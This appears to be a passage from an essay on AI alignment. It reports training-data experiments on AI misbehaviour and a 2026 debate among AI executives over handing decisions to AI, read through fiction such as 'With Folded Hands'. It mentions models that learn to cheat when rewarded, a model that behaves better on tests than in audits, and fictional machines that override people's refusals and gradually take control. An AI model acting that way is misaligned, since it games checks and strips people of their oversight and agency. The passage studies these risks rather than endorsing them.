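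After all four models had gone through the same further training to be safe and helpful, the one trained on documents about good AIs still did best. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. If they are right, keeping stories about hostile AIs such as Skynet out of training data could be a mistake.

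These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, which is much easier than behaving well through a long piece of work. Better test scores may also be a poor guide to behavior elsewhere. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on situations much like their tests, it misbehaved less in those tests but not in separate audits. They also don't think good stories would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

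None of these experiments tested stories about failed paradises, and the effect of such stories is hard to guess. HAL is plainly a villain, but the humanoids are polite, hardworking and devoted to people's safety. A model might learn from them that a helpful machine ignores people's refusals, or it might learn from Underhill's fear that a helpful machine should respect them. Someone writing stories about admirable AIs could also repeat Sledge's mistake by creating machines that never let anyone take a risk.

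### The argument over handing over decisions

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about an idea close to the humanoids' offer. In the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources for the claim that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. She also described an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, that included a vision of a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

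Mills reports the argument that once an AI can cure diseases, prevent disasters and stop people from harming themselves better than any person could, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. For example, the argument's supporters say that if self-driving cars prove safer than human drivers, people should drive much less or not at all. A humanoid gave Underhill the same reason when it stopped his car.

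Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made similar but narrower statements. In February he said of AI that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". In a 2024 essay he imagined one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people, perhaps using human values. Asimov's Machines do a similar job in "The Evitable Conflict". But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

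His rivals objected to any general transfer of power. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", and that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes. He accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

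Amodei and Altman publicly agree on the main question. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will' to AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei also called handing government to AI "a terrible idea". Amodei distinguishes this from letting an AI complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, about which he has mixed views. He would accept limits where automation destroys jobs too quickly, or where AI builds the next generation of AI with too little supervision.

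The distinction is useful, but "With Folded Hands" shows how it could fail. The humanoids gain power in Two Rivers largely by doing tasks for drivers, the police and judges, so nobody needs to appoint them to govern. A law that banned AI rulers but allowed AI assistants would have permitted most of this. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a similar result without any takeover, in which people stop understanding finance, politics and science, much as Forster's engineers stopped understanding the Machine.

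Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman have proposed firmer limits. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes their two principles. One calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the other would require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes, who writes about education and technology, considers this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point about "evolving", since a company that could raise its own limit whenever it built a smarter system would hardly be limited. The proposal would be stronger if someone other than the company set the thresholds.

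Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry expect machines to end up in charge whether or not anyone wants it. He calls this the "silent consensus". In *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from a lecture at Harvard, he notes that his views are not necessarily OpenAI's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes his explanation from the lecture: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable."

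Holding that intuition could help make it true. A company that expects all its competitors to let AI make their decisions has a reason to do so first, even if its directors would rather keep making decisions themselves. Similarly, all ten households on Celest-AI's street left, though most would have stayed if their neighbours had.
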